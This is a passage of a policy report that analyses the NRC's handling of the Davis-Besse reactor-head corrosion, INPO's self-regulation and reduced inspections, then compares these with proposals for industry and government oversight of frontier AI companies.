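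GAO and the NRC disagreed about which figure to compare with the guideline. The NRC argued that the annual figure was only an intermediate step, since nobody had proposed running the plant for a year. It averaged the added risk over a full year, counting none after February, and got an increase of 5 in a million per year, which was within the guideline. GAO's consultants, three engineering professors, compared this to a driver who goes 100 miles per hour a tenth of the time, keeps the car in the garage the rest of the time, and claims an average speed of 10. GAO found no evidence that anyone at the NRC had made this calculation before February 2004.

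The NRC was right that seven weeks of danger are better than a year. But under its method, almost any risk would be acceptable if it was brief enough. A fairer test would compare the total probability over the seven weeks with a limit on total probability. The NRC's guidance on relaxing technical rules set such a limit at 5 in 10 million, and the agency's own estimate for Davis-Besse was ten times higher. The agency replied that this limit applied only to taking equipment out of service, when the risk might be very high for about five hours. GAO agreed that the limit was not directly relevant, but had included it because an NRC official involved in the decision cited it. The agency therefore had no accepted limit for a case like this one.

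The estimate also left out corrosion. The staff considered only cracks that might break off a nozzle, and assumed that any leaking coolant would flash to steam and leave harmless crystals. GAO's consultants thought the staff should have known that corrosion was possible, because boric acid had eaten through carbon steel at almost five inches a year in industry tests in the 1980s. The NRC answered that none of the six similar plants had corroded heads, and that its staff believed FirstEnergy had tried to clean the head.

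The staff did not calculate how uncertain their estimate was. The consultants believed the margin of error would have been large enough to make the estimate's value questionable. Some officials said they had relied largely on the estimate, while another had ignored it.

The NRC's after-the-fact estimate, 6 in 1,000, was more than a thousand times higher than the 2001 figure. The NRC noted that the later analysis covered a full year and included the faulty pumps and sump. The longer period accounts for a factor of about ten. Most of the remaining difference comes from the emergency systems, not the hole. In the main accident sequence of the NRC's final analysis, the chance of a large break was 3 percent, close to the 2 percent per year that the staff had assumed for a failed nozzle. But the chance that emergency cooling would then fail was 16 percent, compared with the 0.27 percent chance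 of core damage that FirstEnergy had supplied in 2001. Even with corrosion included, the 2001 estimate would probably have been far too low, because the sump problems were found only during the shutdown.

### The company's finances

The Inspector General's most damaging finding, in December 2002, was that NRC staff had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The company had told the NRC what an extra shutdown would cost, and according to an internal memo of 21 November, its president had raised the matter with the NRC's head of reactor regulation. A senior official said the staff had considered the large cost to FirstEnergy, particularly if an inspection found no cracks. Reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden" was one of the agency's formal goals. There was also a practical argument for delay, because one engineer thought only two sets of the inspection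 equipment existed in the country and the plant might have stood idle for weeks waiting for one.

The commissioners rejected the report in January 2003. Writing for all of them, Meserve called four of its five findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" and accepted the fifth only in part. He conceded that the staff should have recorded their reasons sooner and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's offer. But he argued that they had considered the cost only after agreeing unanimously that there was no significant safety concern, and that the bulletin had always allowed operators to justify a later date. He added that the inspection had proved the staff right about the nozzles. FirstEnergy found 24 cracks, and the only one that ran around a nozzle did not go all the way through the wall. He called it "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to condemn the decision because of corrosion that nobody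 knew about.

NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, argued instead that the cracks and leaks found in the same inspection had vindicated the staff who wanted the order. Both sides have a point, because the plant was breaking its licence conditions, as the staff had suspected, but no nozzle was close to breaking off.

GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to support or refute the charge about money. It criticised almost every part of the process but did not "necessarily question" the decision itself, given what the agency knew at the time. The Inspector General's evidence shows that the staff considered the cost, a practice the head of reactor regulation openly defended, but not that they put it ahead of safety. But Meserve's unanimous agreement came only in the second vote; three people had voted for the order in the first. Once the staff had judged an accident unlikely, saving FirstEnergy money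 was an obvious reason to wait. Because records are missing, it is impossible to tell whether money also influenced that judgement.

### What the delay changed

The delay kept the reactor running for seven more weeks with only the lining holding back the coolant, but the cavity already existed. The NRC pointed out that a shutdown on 31 December would have revealed the same corrosion. At the average rate in FirstEnergy's 2002 investigation, the cavity would have lengthened by only about a quarter of an inch in seven weeks. Exponent's account allows for faster growth, but also has the cavity well established before the deadline.

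The missed signs did far more harm than the delayed shutdown. If an NRC inspector had insisted on seeing clean steel in April 2000, the leak could have been exposed almost two years earlier, when there was probably much less damage. The inspectors did not understand what they were seeing, and they trusted the company to deal with it. Standards of proof and FirstEnergy's finances had little to do with this failure.

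The NRC's task force concentrated on this second failure. In September 2002 it made 51 recommendations, including training inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion and to keep "a questioning attitude". It also wanted inspectors to examine long-standing problems and postponed modifications, both common at Davis-Besse. The agency rejected two of the recommendations, including one to review how companies weigh costs when planning inspections and repairs. By March 2004 the agency had carried out 21.

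Some of the gaps behind the 2001 decision remained. The NRC, citing a lack of resources, had indefinitely postponed work on improving its estimates of the risk from decaying passive parts such as the reactor head. The task force had not examined the shutdown decision in detail because the Inspector General was already doing so. GAO recommended that the NRC develop specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, including how good the evidence must be. The NRC refused, arguing that its existing rules were sufficient in the vast majority of situations and that its most senior managers could decide the rest.

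## The industry's own inspectors and the comparison with AI

INPO could not order FirstEnergy to do anything, but its evaluators could look into parts of the company that NRC inspectors did not examine, such as its management. Nuclear companies founded INPO because the Three Mile Island accident had hurt all of them, including those with well-run plants. Another accident anywhere could hurt them all again, so each company had a reason to care how the others ran their reactors.

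### How INPO works

*INPO and Safety Culture*, by INPO vice president Felgate (2003), lists the organisation's four programmes as evaluations, training and accreditation, analysis of events, and assistance. Evaluation teams, which include people from other nuclear companies, visit each plant periodically, and INPO monitors operating data between visits. It gives the operator a rating and recommendations but keeps both confidential. The usual argument for confidentiality is that staff will be franker with colleagues from other plants than with a regulator that publishes its findings.

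Most of the pressure to improve comes from other chief executives, who learn how their plants compare and do not want a weak one to endanger the rest. Insurance adds to the pressure, because a company must belong to INPO to buy a policy from the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and INPO's inspections influence the premium (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*).

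INPO has also used the government's power. Trout cites a case from Joseph Rees's history of INPO in which the institute got a nuclear company's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC. Peer pressure worked in that case partly because the NRC could revoke licences.

### INPO and Davis-Besse

INPO did not get the reactor head cleaned. Its ratings of Davis-Besse before 2002 do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether its evaluators missed the signs of a leak or warned FirstEnergy without effect.

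Working notes in the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) mention letters from 1993 and 1995 in which industry groups assured the agency that existing boric acid programmes would find leaks before they became a real problem. The task force eventually blamed the industry, FirstEnergy and the NRC for failing to follow up experience at other plants, according to the summary in *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

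After the discovery, INPO set up a working group and made safety culture the theme of its 2002 conference for chief executives. In November 2002 it issued a report to the industry on the causes. According to Felgate's summary, these included an excessive focus on production and poorly run programmes for boric acid and for correcting problems. INPO asked managers at each plant in the report to discuss Davis-Besse as a case study, assess their own safety culture and list any long-unexplained abnormal conditions. It also promised to discuss safety culture more openly and "better detect the symptoms".

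A list of unexplained conditions is a good idea, but it might not have helped at Davis-Besse, where staff had explanations for the leak rate, the rust and the clogged filters. INPO's evaluators were also supposed to know some of the symptoms already, since Felgate's slides list "lingering/unreported problems" among the things they looked for. The same slides, from a year after the discovery, list a clear definition of safety culture as something still to be done.

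The request for self-assessment is open to Thomas Murley's objection that a plant with a poor culture will find nothing wrong with itself. This had already happened at Davis-Besse, where the plant's own auditors praised the cleaning of the reactor head without looking at it. INPO's visits only partly address this problem, because its evaluators are independent of the plant but still work for the industry.

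Murley thought nobody could quantify safety culture but that a regulator could watch for concrete signs of decline. His slides in the NRC's *Proceedings of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Safety Culture Workshop* (2003) list signs such as superficial explanations of odd equipment behaviour, a backlog of design changes and a weak response to other plants' experience. Davis-Besse fits all of these, but Murley was speaking a year after the corrosion was discovered, so the fit is weak evidence that the list would predict the next case. He also warned that the usual performance figures worsen only when a plant is well into its decline.

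### Who assesses safety culture

The NRC itself began research in the mid-1980s on how organisations affect safety, and later tried to build the results into its risk estimates. Ashok Thadani, its research director, told the workshop recorded in the NRC transcript that the agency then decided this was a very difficult area for it to be in and ended the research. Canada, Spain and Ukraine went on to use the methods, as did the consultants at Davis-Besse after the corrosion.

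The NRC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, saw no need to reverse that decision. In *Safety Culture* (2003), a letter to the agency's chairman, they argued that inspectors could already see the effects of a poor culture in specific failures. They wrote that broader evaluations, of things like managers' emphasis on safety and employees' attitudes, "belong to the industry", and mentioned that INPO routinely made them. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, had told the workshop that regulators should not try to regulate culture at all, because they could not do so objectively and might turn it into a minimum standard.

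The NRC relied on INPO to judge each plant's culture, but INPO kept its verdicts private and had just asked the plants to assess themselves.

To fill the gap, GAO recommended in 2004 that the NRC develop a way to assess safety culture at the plants. The NRC refused because it considered such assessments subjective and safety culture a matter for management. Its concern about subjectivity was reasonable. George Apostolakis, who chaired the workshop, opened it by admitting, "I still don't know what a good safety culture is". But the NRC did not need to define a good safety culture to ask why a plant had put off the same modification 11 times.

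The NRC has since written safety culture into some of its procedures. Under a procedure of May 2026, inspectors who follow up a white finding, one step worse than green, check whether the plant's own analysis of the cause considered safety culture. Davis-Besse was green until workers found the cavity, so this check would have come too late. Under another procedure, from September 2026, inspectors confirm that employees feel free to raise safety concerns. This check is useful, but the consultants at Davis-Besse found that people there confused this freedom with safety culture as a whole.

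### The case for INPO

INPO's defenders point out that no US plant has had an accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since 1979. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, gives INPO much of the credit. He told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026). Camacho also cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

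The improvement has continued. King (2026) reports in an NRC staff paper, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, that the number of accident precursors each year has fallen by about 60 percent since 2000, and that emergency shutdowns are about half as common as in the early 2000s. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed. King credits physical changes to the plants, better maintenance and extra safety equipment, some of which INPO may have encouraged.

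These figures also measure how smoothly plants run more than they measure slow, hidden damage. A plant can have few shutdowns and well-trained operators while acid corrodes its reactor head.

Other industries have still found the model attractive. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the presidential commission on the disaster recommended that oil companies create a safety institute like INPO and keep it separate from their lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute. The companies created the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011 but put it inside the lobby group.

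### Fewer government inspections

INPO's reputation matters more now that the NRC is inspecting less. In March 2026 the NRC's commissioners approved changes that would cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent when combined with changes made in 2025 and others still proposed for security. King's figures show annual hours at a typical two-reactor site falling from 2,018 to 1,245. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) justifies the cut by citing 25 years of safe operation under an inspection system that began in April 2000. That period includes the last two years of corrosion at Davis-Besse.

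Several of the changes bear directly on what went wrong there:

- Inspectors will spend fewer hours reviewing boric acid corrosion.
- They will treat a loss of safety margin as minor, and normally leave it out of their public reports, if the equipment can still do its job.
- The team inspection of how a plant finds and fixes problems will take place every three years instead of every two, with a smaller team and a narrower scope. The staff had wanted to abolish it as a regular inspection, but the commissioners kept it, according to Herrera (2026), in *Staff Requirements*.

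Each plant keeps its two resident inspectors, and operators must still correct every violation. But King acknowledges that "some latent issues may be missed" and that the NRC may be slower to notice the early signs of declining safety. The official who signed for the NRC's Midwestern region, which includes Ohio, formally declined to concur. The paper mentions a dissent over the new threshold for recording findings, but the NRC has not published the dissent. An NRC employee told CNN that inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find", including significant safety problems.

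Nieh has defended the plans partly by arguing that the industry's own safety culture is extremely robust. INPO is best placed to judge that claim, but the public cannot see INPO's evidence. Security oversight is also shifting toward the industry. By 2028 the plants will lead their own mock-attack drills while the NRC observes, according to *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026).

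INPO's reach is also less certain than it was. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it, but membership is voluntary and some reactor startups are holding off on joining. By Camacho's count, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers.

The commissioners have told their staff to assess the combined effects of the changes, with a target date of December 2028, and then review the NRC's agreement with INPO. They can restore inspections if safety performance declines significantly, although Murley's warning about late indicators applies here too. Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, senior Democrats on the congressional appropriations committees, wrote to the NRC in September 2026 to ask for its safety analyses and any internal dissents (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

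### Proposals for AI

Some writers on AI policy want AI companies to build something like INPO. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues that leading developers share a reputation, as nuclear companies do, and that one disaster could turn the public against all of them. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body founded by large AI companies, might grow into an equivalent but has "a very long way to go". Trout doubts that competitors will build one on their own and proposes requiring them to buy insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a jointly owned mutual insurer that would also police their safety. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws lessons for AI from voluntary safety schemes in nuclear power and aviation.

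Davis-Besse seems to come up rarely in this debate. Trout relies on Three Mile Island and the reforms that followed, the flattering part of INPO's history. Davis-Besse deserves at least as much attention, because the corrosion there went on for years when INPO was already fully established.

The plan with the most political support in 2026 was instead for a standards body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which brokers pay for and a federal agency supervises. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed it in July. As Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) describe in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit AI models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Nguyen and colleagues would let companies pay for shared testing tools but not for the work of deciding what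 counts as safe.

### Evidence, publication and the power to stop

FirstEnergy supplied most of the evidence about its reactor head, and the NRC did not check it. Outside evaluators of AI depend on the companies even more. Nguyen and colleagues note that each company decides whether to give access, and does so under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. They want companies to commit to several years of access and funding together, so that no company can quietly withdraw either.

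Non-disclosure agreements can also limit what an evaluator publishes. Nguyen and colleagues want a standards body to decide at the start what can be disclosed. Its ratings would be unclassified, its detailed findings would stay confidential to the company, and details of what a model can do would be classified. If the body published its ratings, the public would learn more from it than from INPO, which keeps even its ratings private.

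Nguyen and colleagues expect such a body to produce findings that matter for national security, which would justify some secrecy. But the more it withheld, the more the public would have to trust it without being able to check its findings.

A company can choose to hold back a dangerous model, but outsiders cannot count on it to do so. FirstEnergy brought its shutdown forward only after the NRC had drafted an order. Under Hassabis's plan, review would at first be voluntary, so a company could avoid it.

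Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). The NRC also had strong powers, but in 2001 it negotiated instead of using them.

American proposals differ on this point. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework under which a government centre would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block the release. If the centre missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) would have the government set the standards and intervene in an emergency, subject to prompt court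 review. That would at least settle in advance whether the government may act when its existing rules fall short, a question that troubled NRC staff in 2001.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Engineers understood the danger of boric acid long before Davis-Besse, and the plant's licence allowed no leakage through the nozzles. AI has nothing comparable. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science of testing the most advanced models, and that a certificate issued at one time means little for a system that keeps changing. Someone inspecting an AI system could therefore be diligent and honest and still not know what to look for.

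The NRC had two inspectors at the plant every working day who had a legal right to go where they wanted. Outside evaluators of AI models usually need the company's consent for access. The resident inspectors did not prevent the damage at Davis-Besse, but without them the NRC would have had even less chance of noticing the rust.

Competition is another difference. When nuclear companies founded INPO, most sold electricity in separate territories and lost little by sharing what they knew. AI companies compete for the same customers, so one that cuts corners may gain an advantage while the others share the damage to the industry's reputation. This makes an AI version of INPO harder to create, and it is the main reason Trout wants the government to require insurance.

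AI is easier to inspect in one way. FirstEnergy had to shut down its reactor before anyone could examine the nozzles, which gave both the company and the NRC a reason to wait. Evaluators can test a copy of an AI model without switching off the one customers are using.
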